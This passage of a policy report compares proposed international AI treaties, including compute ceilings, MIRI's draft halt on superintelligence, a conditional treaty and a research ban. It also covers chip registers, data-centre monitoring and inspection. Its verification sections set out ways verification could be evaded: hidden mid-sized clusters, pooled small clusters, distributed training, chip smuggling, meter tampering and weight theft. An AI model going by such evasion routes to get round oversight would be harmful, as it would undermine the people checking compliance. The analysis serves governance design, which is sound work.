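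Other proposals start regulating at quite different levels. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Rebecca Scholefield and two colleagues, lists thresholds of 10²³ FLOP in a treaty by Tolga Bilge, 10²⁴ in the aviation-style scheme of Trager and colleagues, and 10²⁵ in PauseAI's plan. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵, and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. The highest figure is 100,000 times Miotti and Wasil's Danger Threshold. This range suggests that nobody has yet derived the number from evidence about harm.

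### A halt on work towards superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combine a compute ceiling with a ban on some research. Their text revises the draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They published the paper in November 2025 and a shorter conference version in July 2026.

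Under Article I, each party would not develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means" and would stop everyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. The article would also forbid activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. MIRI's *Summary* describes this article as modelled on Article I of the NPT, but the resemblance is loose because every party would give up the technology. Under the NPT, only the states without nuclear weapons do so, through Article II. Scher and colleagues say their version has to be stronger. The NPT has survived the arrival of four more nuclear-armed states, but in their view one superintelligence anywhere would be too many.

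The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that in advance, so the text adds a presumption. If a developer exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties will assume that it is trying to build a superintelligence. In practice, then, the ban depends on its numbers:

- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP**, all training runs are illegal.
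- **Above 10²³ FLOP**, so is any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- **Between 10²² FLOP and those limits**, a developer must report the run in advance, hand over the code, give inspectors access to the data and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must agree in writing before it starts.
- **Below 10²² FLOP**, anyone may train without asking.

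The conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper gives the same figures of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but the 10²³ limit appears only in the full text. They note there that 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly less than some well-known 2025 models took to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴.

Miotti and Wasil chose the same ceiling as Scher and colleagues but count operations differently. They define FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers and give no rule for converting operations in the shorter formats that AI chips also use. Scher and colleagues count either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its total by changing formats.

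The agreement is also more lenient about existing models. By its drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were already public. The agreement accepts that governments can't recall those weights and lets people keep using the models. Its technical body could also permit training runs above the ceiling for purposes such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing.

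The United States and China would govern the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus. Either could veto a decision of the technical body. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke (2026) uses a similar figure of about seven months in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

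This arrangement differs greatly from the earlier version at If Anyone Builds It, in which a council of fifteen would have taken most decisions by majority and a developer could have started a medium-sized training run if the agency did not respond within thirty days. In the later text, a lack of response counts as a refusal. A university in Brazil or India that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written consent from two foreign governments.

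Article VIII is the research ban. It covers four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- ways to spread training over many sites, which would let developers avoid monitored facilities
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would class each activity as either prohibited or controlled, which means governments would monitor it. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work would also be banned. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general AI abilities.

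### A halt that waits for warning signs

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once public AI safety institutes judged that AI had come "too close to loss of control". The treaty would not affect the AI of 2024 or future systems built for a single task. Developers could also keep building more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a threshold such as 0.002% a year, which the article describes as the level of risk society accepts from nuclear reactors.

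The fuller version in *International Agreements on AI Safety* is triggered instead by audits, which it requires above a compute threshold that the institutes would set. If the institutes judge that a model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, governments must pause its development. The rule would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. It has no exemption for an international laboratory, unlike Bilge's treaty, under which a joint laboratory would build the models too large for companies.

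The halt proposed in TIME depends on how far AI as a whole has advanced, while the paper's depends on each model separately. Under the paper's rule, a company could continue with a slightly weaker model after the institutes had stopped its rival's. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the treaty as a proposal "to pause AI" when the institutes find its risks unacceptable, which sounds closer to the TIME version. Negotiators would have to settle which rule applies, since it determines whether the treaty stops all the competing companies or only some of them.

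A conditional halt is politically attractive because governments give up little until the danger is close. But somebody has to recognise the danger in time, and tests that cannot prove a model safe cannot show that its risk is 0.002% rather than 2%. Tests can also raise false alarms. Luca Righetti, a researcher whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that can answer biology questions can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. He would prefer tests that could persuade a sceptical government, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts do better with the model's help.

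Scher and colleagues give a more basic reason not to wait. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.

### Four cases

The differences are easier to see when the same activities come before each treaty.

| Case | Secure Chips Agreement | Global compute cap | Halt on superintelligence | Conditional treaty |
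|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company plans a run ten times the largest so far | Allowed in a certified country if its regulator agrees | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed with audits, unless the institutes find an unacceptable risk |
| A university plans a run below 10²¹ FLOP | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless it tests a prohibited method | Allowed |
| A firm retrains a downloaded open-weight model | Allowed | Forbidden if the model took more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Free below 10²² FLOP of new training, with approval up to 10²³, forbidden above | Depends on how the institutes count compute |
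| A government imports chips for weather forecasting | Allowed if certified, otherwise only in small quantities | Allowed | Normally approved for members and refused to others | Allowed |

The company's training run, at ten times the largest so far, would take at least 2×10²⁶ FLOP, because GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵. That is at least 200 times the two ceilings of 10²⁴, so raising either ceiling tenfold would still not allow it. Under the conditional treaty, the company could start the run but might have to stop after spending most of the money. It would then have a strong reason to dispute the institutes' findings.

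The university's run is small, since one H100 at its rated speed could perform 10²¹ FLOP in under twelve days. The research ban in Article VIII could still apply, because it targets experiments with more efficient ways to train general models, and these can be tiny. Under that agreement, a small run with a new method could be illegal while a run a thousand times larger with approved methods went ahead. The compute cap has no such rule, but it would regulate a run of 5×10²¹ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would leave unregulated.

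Suppose the firm in the third case has downloaded DeepSeek-R1. It is already in breach of the compute cap because it possesses a system above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would let it keep the model and make modest changes. Their articles on training contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a firm could retrain it many times and stay below 10²² FLOP each time. This looks like an oversight that a better definition could fix. The Secure Chips Agreement doesn't cover model weights. The firm's position under the conditional treaty is unclear because researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count compute used after the initial training, as Scholefield and colleagues report.

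Because Belfield's agreement aims to limit spread, it could refuse a large order of chips to a weather service in an uncertified country while a company in a certified one trained the most powerful model in history. The forecasters' use would be harmless, but exporters would judge the buyer's country rather than the chips' purpose. Scher and colleagues are stricter towards non-members, which would need authorisation even for advanced chips unrelated to AI, though they could still rent computing time inside a member country. A member's weather service could expect approval, but would have to give two weeks' notice of the delivery and keep any sizeable cluster in a declared facility.

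### Better algorithms

Better algorithms weaken every limit based on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years after a treaty took effect would achieve what required 2.7×10²⁵ FLOP at the start, which is more than GPT-4 took. After a little over four years, it would achieve what required 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

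Finke concludes that a ceiling on training compute, even one below what developers commonly use, would not pause AI progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. It would slow progress by removing one of the main sources of improvement.

The usual reply is to lower the ceiling. Miotti and Wasil expect this, and members of their proposed treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. National regulation tends to raise thresholds instead. Belfield notes that governments meant the 10²⁶ threshold to rise over time so that it would cover only the few largest models. A rising threshold lets regulators keep watching the frontier as models grow, but a treaty meant to hold abilities at a fixed level has to lower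 its threshold.

Lowering the treaty's compute limits would bring more and more people under it. Scher and colleagues keep the earlier draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters, which very few individuals reach. As algorithms improve, that limit would have to fall to a third of its value every year to give the same assurance, reaching about five H100s after one year and less than one after three. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so after four years the limit would be down to the capacity of an ordinary PC. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

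In their draft, as in the earlier one, an emergency cut to a threshold lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The earlier draft let a majority of the fifteen council members make the cut permanent, but the new one requires both the United States and China to agree. The new draft is weaker because if the two countries deadlock, the threshold returns to its old level, which allows more capable models each year.

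Belfield's agreement holds up somewhat better because it is tied to the newest chips instead of a fixed amount of computation. He concedes, though, that countries without access would have a stronger motive to find methods that need fewer chips. Under the conditional treaty, auditors assess a model's abilities directly. But a compute threshold determines which models they audit, so the threshold needs the same constant revision.

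### More training and heavier use

A developer can also improve a finished model by training it further or letting it do more computation for each answer, for example to work through a problem at length. Running a model is called inference, and extra inference doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't training by any of these definitions.

The 10²³ FLOP limit on retraining old models deals with the first method reasonably well, because it stops large modifications while letting firms adapt a model to their own work. Scher and colleagues admit that a major new technique for getting more out of a small amount of retraining would threaten the agreement, perhaps with little warning.

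Their proposal is weaker on inference. They saw early signs, beginning with OpenAI's o-series of models, that progress was starting to depend less on huge training runs. They still left inference on existing models largely unrestricted because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to developing superintelligence. Models have since become far more capable, and an agreement that took effect now would leave today's models running, including any that could help design their successors.

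Inspectors could watch for dangerous uses, much as AI companies already look for customers trying to make biological weapons. But Scher and colleagues say that verifying that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research is much harder than verifying that nobody is training a new one. They would rather stop early enough to avoid the problem. That made sense as advice in 2025, but a government that starts later can't regain the lost time by following it.

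The compute cap forbids the use of any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, so large models would have to be shut down, but a model just under the cap could still run on as many chips as its owner could find. Limits on chips restrict both training and inference, because a country that can't buy chips in quantity can neither train a frontier model nor run one on a large scale. The Secure Chips Agreement therefore handles inference in uncertified countries better than any training limit, but it doesn't restrict inference in certified ones.

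### Forbidding research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they include them because the compute limit would otherwise have to keep falling until it covered home computers. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so few chips that a compute limit would not cover it at all.

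The ban's scope is hard to determine in advance, because researchers are usually trying to find out whether a method will "significantly increase" a model's abilities. The exemption for applied work has the same problem. A cheaper way to train a model that reads X-rays might work just as well on a general model, leaving the scientist with a prohibited result from permitted research. Under the draft, governments would set up secure channels for reporting such accidents, and officials would answer researchers' questions about what the ban covers. This guidance would help honest researchers, but it would also give officials great power over a field whose direction they would have to guess.

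The nearest precedent is American nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory, unless officials release it. It is unclear whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that claimed to reveal the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also mention the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

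Neither precedent fits AI very well. Nuclear secrecy grew out of a wartime state programme, whereas companies and universities around the world already share the knowledge behind current AI. The Asilomar rules were voluntary and came from the scientists themselves. In the agreement's favour, Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, and that most of them want legal, well-paid jobs. A ban on funding and publication would probably slow the field considerably, though some people would evade it. It would also stop work with obvious benefits, such as chips that use less electricity, and Scher and colleagues accept that the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

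### When the limits would end

None of these proposals has a settled way to end its restrictions. The agency in Miotti and Wasil's treaty could lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a research field with a record of solving safety problems over some years and a consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They think this could take decades. Belfield's restriction would end for each country when that country complies.

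Finke reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none that sets conditions under which the whole treaty lapses because it has done its job. AI negotiators would therefore have to invent them, and Finke thinks the qualities they would want conflict. A condition that tracks the real danger, such as the judgement of an expert council, leaves room for dispute over whether it has been met. A clear condition, such as a list of technical problems to solve, encourages companies to satisfy the wording without making AI safer. A fixed end date is the clearest, but developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last years preparing to race.

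Finke suggests a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming. Governments could then sign before settling the hardest scientific question. A short first period would also suit the compute limits, which work best when new. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year for a decade, which is a crude extrapolation, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.7×10¹⁹ to have the same effect. One H100 can do that much computation in five hours. A halt lasting decades would therefore depend mostly on the research ban.

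## Tracking chips, data centres and powerful systems

Limits on chips and training are of little use unless outsiders can check whether anyone has exceeded them. The IAEA faces the same problem with uranium and plutonium, and its basic method is to count them. Most plans for monitoring AI borrow this method.

### How the IAEA keeps account of nuclear material

A state with a safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it. Plant operators record what arrives, what leaves and what they lose in processing, and the state reports the totals. Inspectors compare the records with the reports, count fuel assemblies, and measure and sample material in powder, liquid or gas form. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They also take environmental samples, because traces of uranium or plutonium can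 reveal work that a state hasn't declared.

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency says its work in 2024 covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations.

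Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to decide how much missing material matters. It uses a threshold called the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, it is 25 kg in uranium enriched to 20% or more and 75 kg in less enriched uranium.

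These figures are conventions. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, points out that the US Department of Energy, for example, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. An AI agency would face the same trade-off whenever it lowered a threshold.

The agency also has to detect missing material early enough for governments to react. It estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn diverted plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, and three to twelve months if it started with uranium enriched to less than 20%. Inspectors look for both a single large removal and a series of small ones that add up to a significant quantity.

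Iran shows how much nuclear material can go unverified when inspectors stop counting it. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, but on 30 July 2025 it told Iran in a letter that its check on the country's stock was overdue (IAEA, 2025). Before the Israeli and American attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

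A year after the attacks, Iran still hadn't told the agency how much had survived or where it was. Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that returning inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact. The agency could not force its way in, but it knew how much it had lost track of because it had counted beforehand. An AI inspectorate that started work during a crisis would have no earlier count to rely on.

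### What an AI inspectorate could count

Inspectors could count chips, data centres, training runs, finished models or incidents, though nothing in AI is as easy to count as kilograms of plutonium. They would learn something different from each count.

Chips are the closest match to uranium, and each can carry a unique number. A complete count would show how much computing a country could do, but not what the computing was for, since the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

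Data centres are easier to find but harder to define. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI, counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are near each other, which as a rule of thumb means less than 10 km apart. The buildings need not share a network. This definition is good enough for a database, but a treaty would need a more precise one, because an owner could dispute whether two buildings were one site or two.

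The treaty drafts mostly restrict training runs, so a count of runs would be the most direct evidence of compliance. But a run leaves no residue on the chips for inspectors to sample afterwards, so they depend on records made at the time. Records of a run's size can also understate a model's ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews research on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability with far less compute.

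A regulator could use a register of finished models to look up who is responsible for each one and how it performed in tests. But the register would include only models that their developers had reported, and it couldn't list every copy of those models.

Of the things a treaty could track, only incidents show what has gone wrong. The EU's AI Act already requires some developers to report them. But inc

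idents come too late for a treaty meant to prevent a first disaster, and a lack of reports may only mean that nobody was looking for them.

Under the more detailed proposals, inspectors would count chips to learn where large training runs are possible, and then check the runs themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes total FLOP as the main trigger because it is simple and objective. Finer measures, such as memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, would be kept for follow-up investigations.

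### Why sixteen chips

Scher and colleagues set their limit for unmonitored clusters at 16 H100-equivalents partly by working out how long a small cluster would take to reach their training limits:

time = threshold ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only a share of their rated speed, known as utilisation. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen of them at 40% utilisation perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4×10¹⁵, operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days; 10²³, the ceiling for retraining an older model, in about six months; and 10²⁴, at which the draft bans training, in about five years.

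Scher and colleagues get shorter times because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Sixteen chips would then reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Since the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, these figures are better for judging how well the rule would stop a determined cheat. Two years is a much smaller safety margin than five, and they accept that the limit may have to drop to eight chips.

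Larger clusters are faster but also easier to find:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation | Time on the assumptions of Scher and colleagues | How hard they think it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 9½ months | 4 months | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Just over a day | Probably easy |
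| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |

The mid-sized clusters in the table are the main worry, because the smallest are slow and the largest are easy to spot. A hidden cluster of several hundred chips could break the ban within a few months, and inspectors might well not find it in that time.

Small clusters become dangerous when their owners pool them. If pooling caused no slowdown, a hundred clusters of sixteen chips each would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days, while one cluster alone would take five years. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a fast connection or work together on a task, wherever they are, and it forbids owners to split or move chips to stay under the limit. This rule covers pooled clusters, but an inspector who visited any one of the sites would see a cluster of legal size.

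The right threshold for registering clusters depends on the training limit it supports. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A register with that threshold covers the leading companies, but it would be useless for enforcing a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which such a cluster could pass within hours. If governments banned only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, they could raise the registration limit from 16 chips to 1,600, and an unregistered cluster would still need about five years to reach the training limit. Much of the MIRI plan's intrusiveness comes from its low training limit.

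### How many chips there are

By early 2026, the AI chips sold worldwide had a combined computing capacity equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI bases its estimates on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, and covers the five largest designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The estimates are careful, but nobody has an inventory to check them against.

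The total roughly tripled in 2025, and the computing power sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s.

If a treaty defined its own significant quantity as the number of chips that could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, the threshold would be about 960 H100s at 40% utilisation, or roughly one in every 15,000 of the early 2026 total. A register that was 99.9% complete would still leave inspectors unaware of 15,000 chips, enough to finish the prohibited run in two days.

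The largest data centres are a different problem, because their locations are well known. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing, compared with the city of San Diego's average use of about 800. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene with 824.

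Epoch AI estimates that the largest computing site had a capacity of about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and that this record has doubled every seven months since, so it should now be above a million. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 40 minutes. The IAEA can allow a month between checks on highly enriched uranium, but inspectors could not visit a site like this often enough. They would have to monitor it continuously or have its owner switch it off.

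Monitoring only the dozen or so best-known data centres would miss most of the world's AI chips. When Epoch AI launched its database of large data centres, the 13 American sites in it held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The database was new and covered few sites, so the remaining chips were not necessarily hidden.

### Following a chip from the factory

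A chip register works best if it starts when the chips are made. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring would start with the fabrication of processors and their memory and continue through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This is practical because the supply chain depends on few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC alone has around 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors.

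Governments would have 120 days to register their existing clusters, listing each one's location, its chips and how they are connected. They would update the list at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on it until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could remove working chips from the list by calling them scrap. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also have sellers verify the identity of buyers, as banks do with new customers.

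Chips can be moved after they are sold, so a register needs a way to confirm where they are. Ansari describes a method that uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge, and the time the reply takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. One study he cites put the cost of a network of several dozen such servers at under $1 million over several years.

Satellites and electricity records offer a check that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling, enough to need a substation and to give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Epoch AI finds and measures data centres using commercial satellite images, building permits, news and company statements. If a private research group can do that, a government would struggle to hide a very large data centre from foreign intelligence.

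The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an agency would need new images several times a year.

AI data centres are hard to identify from their power use alone. A thousand H100s draw 0.7 megawatts, about as much as a large office building. Aluminium smelters use as much power as big data centres, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit all of them. Inspectors also can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by its power use. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises a false alarm, which a government would want to know before using it to accuse another.

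### Checking what the chips are doing

Inside a data centre, inspectors can check the chips against the register and inspect the wiring. With the algorithms of 2025, training a model required chips to exchange far more data than running one did, so slow cables between chips could effectively limit a site to running existing models. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to monitored chips, and any chips whose use they could not verify would stay switched off. There is a precedent for a permanent presence in the American nuclear industry, where the regulator bases two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant.

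Operators would also declare each job they ran, and inspectors could check a declaration by rerunning part of the job. In the version Ansari reviews, the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training, along with a record of the data used. An inspector picks a segment, repeats it from one saved point and compares the result with the next saved point. Inspectors could do this on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, to protect trade secrets. A match is good evidence that the declared run happened as described, but it can't rule out other runs, so inspectors also need to know that the declared jobs account for all the chips' time.

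Software can help spot undeclared training. Programs that monitor power, network traffic and processor activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. At that rate, they would misclassify about five hundred jobs a day at a cloud company that ran ten thousand. Nobody has systematically tested the programs against customers who try to mislead them.

The most ambitious plans would build monitoring into the chip. An H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. They would be enough for a regulator dealing with a cooperative company, but not for a rival government. One proposed replacement is a second processor in a sealed enclosure, which would count operations, sign the records and wipe its secret keys if anyone opened the case. Nobody has built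 one and tested it against physical attack.

People remain the best source on small secret sites, where instruments are weakest. Even a concealed data centre needs builders, cooling engineers and AI researchers, and any of them may talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification for sites of every size down to 16 chips, whereas satellites are little help at 1,000 chips and none at 100. They expect people to come forward because governments would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were already widespread. This seems too hopeful for countries where informants risk prison or worse, which are also where outsiders would most want them.

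### What works today

Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, reviewed the literature up to April 2026 and rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Several received more than one rating, depending on how strong a version is needed.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring, analysis of trade data, on-site inspection, export controls |
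| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, identity checks on customers, software that verifies a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant meters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Cryptographic locks that several governments must open before a large run can start |

His main conclusion is that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature. The available ones mostly suit a government that regulates companies on its own territory, where it can demand records and punish lies. His ratings are somewhat more encouraging than that conclusion, because he also considers physical inspection, power monitoring and chip registries well suited to a treaty, and all three are usable now or soon. A treaty could start with inspectors and paperwork, though it would be slower, more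 intrusive and more expensive than one that relied on trustworthy chips.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach the market in sufficient numbers. He puts the total at six to eight years or more. He fears this will be too late, because the plan depends on a handful of companies making all the advanced chips, and he thinks that concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. He based these dates on his reading of other people's forecasts and did not survey experts, so they are best treated as rough guesses.

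The second half of his timetable may be too slow. Epoch AI notes that computing power is growing so fast that chips sold in the last two years provide most of the world's total. Chips with meters could therefore provide most of it within two or three years of their launch. Scher and colleagues add that owners could refit existing chips in one or two years if a register already showed where the chips were. But the old chips would still exist, and a forbidden run needs only a thousand of them.

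Ansari proposes that tampering with the meters should leave evidence an inspector can find later, which is the standard the IAEA applies to its seals. The meters would not have to be impossible to break. A national laboratory can probably defeat any chip it possesses, but attacking thousands one by one is slow. He considers it a more serious risk that a government would plant a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it.

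### The hardest gaps

**Chips already in circulation.** No register has tracked existing chips since they left the factory, so governments would have to locate them through sales records, inspections and offers to buy them back. Scher and colleagues reject registering only new chips and waiting for the old ones to become a small share of the total, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. But their draft is inconsistent about how long the search would take. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 chips under monitoring, while the appendix's timetable has clusters of about 100 chips registered by day 100 and those near the 16-chip limit only in the second year. On the slower, more believable schedule, almost every country would be in breach of the treaty within months of joining.

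Smuggling makes the search harder. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and a million H100s had probably reached China illegally by late 2025. Even the lower figure is about a hundred times the 960 chips that could complete a banned training run in a month. The estimate's tenfold range also shows how poorly anyone tracks chips now.

**Training spread over many sites.** Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the frontier. If it can, looking for large buildings will become much less useful, but spreading out the chips doesn't reduce the number needed. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 80 H100s for a year or 960 for a month, wherever they are. One critic quoted by Ansari therefore goes too far in thinking that governments could then control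 AI only by controlling all networked computing, which is at best unrealistic. Dispersed training is a reason to put more effort into records of manufacture and sale, which work equally well for scattered chips, and less into satellites.

An inspector who can read a company's code and data could pass trade secrets to a competitor, and under the MIRI draft the inspectors would represent the United States and China. The draft would require a log of everything they looked at and bar them from removing storage devices or data. In principle, secure areas on the chips could confirm facts about a training run without revealing its contents, but Ansari reports that the H100's secure area does not work for jobs that use many chips together, as all frontier training does.

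The same problem is more serious for military computers. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites, and it concedes that others might see this as unfair. This arrangement would also weaken verification where a government would be most likely to run a secret project. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors worked around such secrecy by staying outside former missile factories and weighing, and sometimes X-raying, vehicles big enough to carry a missile. That worked because a missile has to leave by the gate, but checking vehicles would not detect a trained model sent out over a cable.

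Tracking hardware cannot recover a model once its weights have been copied. The weights of the largest models run to terabytes, which may make a theft slightly easier to notice, but a terabyte takes less than 15 minutes to copy over a fast connection. The thief would not need a registered data centre to run the model. Sixteen H100s, which fall within the limit for unmonitored clusters, have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. An agency would therefore have to use its register before any theft, to identify the sites that hold dangerous weights and check how well their owners guard them.

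## Regulatory authorities, national and international

Inspectors can check how well a company guards its model weights only if someone has the legal power to let them in and to act on what they find. The proposals therefore call for regulators, but a regulator can do at least five quite different jobs:

- **Setting standards:** deciding what is acceptable, such as how much security a laboratory needs.
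- **Testing:** finding out what a particular model can do.
- **Licensing:** giving or refusing permission to train a model or release it.
- **Inspecting:** checking records, computers and premises to see whether a developer is doing what it declared.
- **Punishing:** fining a company, closing it or prosecuting its managers.

Few regulators perform all five functions. The IAEA sets safeguards standards and carries out inspections, but it does not issue licences and leaves punishment to governments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market. An "FDA for AI" would therefore be a much stronger body than an "IAEA for AI".

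### Why a treaty needs both levels

A treaty binds states, while AI companies are governed by national law, so an international agency can't search an office in California or fine a company in Hangzhou unless the law there allows it. The nuclear system handles this by leaving most of the daily work to states. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material for IAEA inspectors to check, and national regulators decide who may build and operate a reactor.

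Thorough international inspection also came late. Haydn Belfield points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the first safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered only research reactors and small power reactors. States did not settle its standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after founding the agency. An AI agency would probably also need to build on national regulators, and it might have less than thirteen years to develop thorough inspections.

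National regulators alone are not enough, because a model trained in a country with lax rules can do harm anywhere. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) notes that running a model takes far less computing power than creating one, so many more people could use a dangerous model than could build it. Each government also has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly if it suspects that other governments are doing so.

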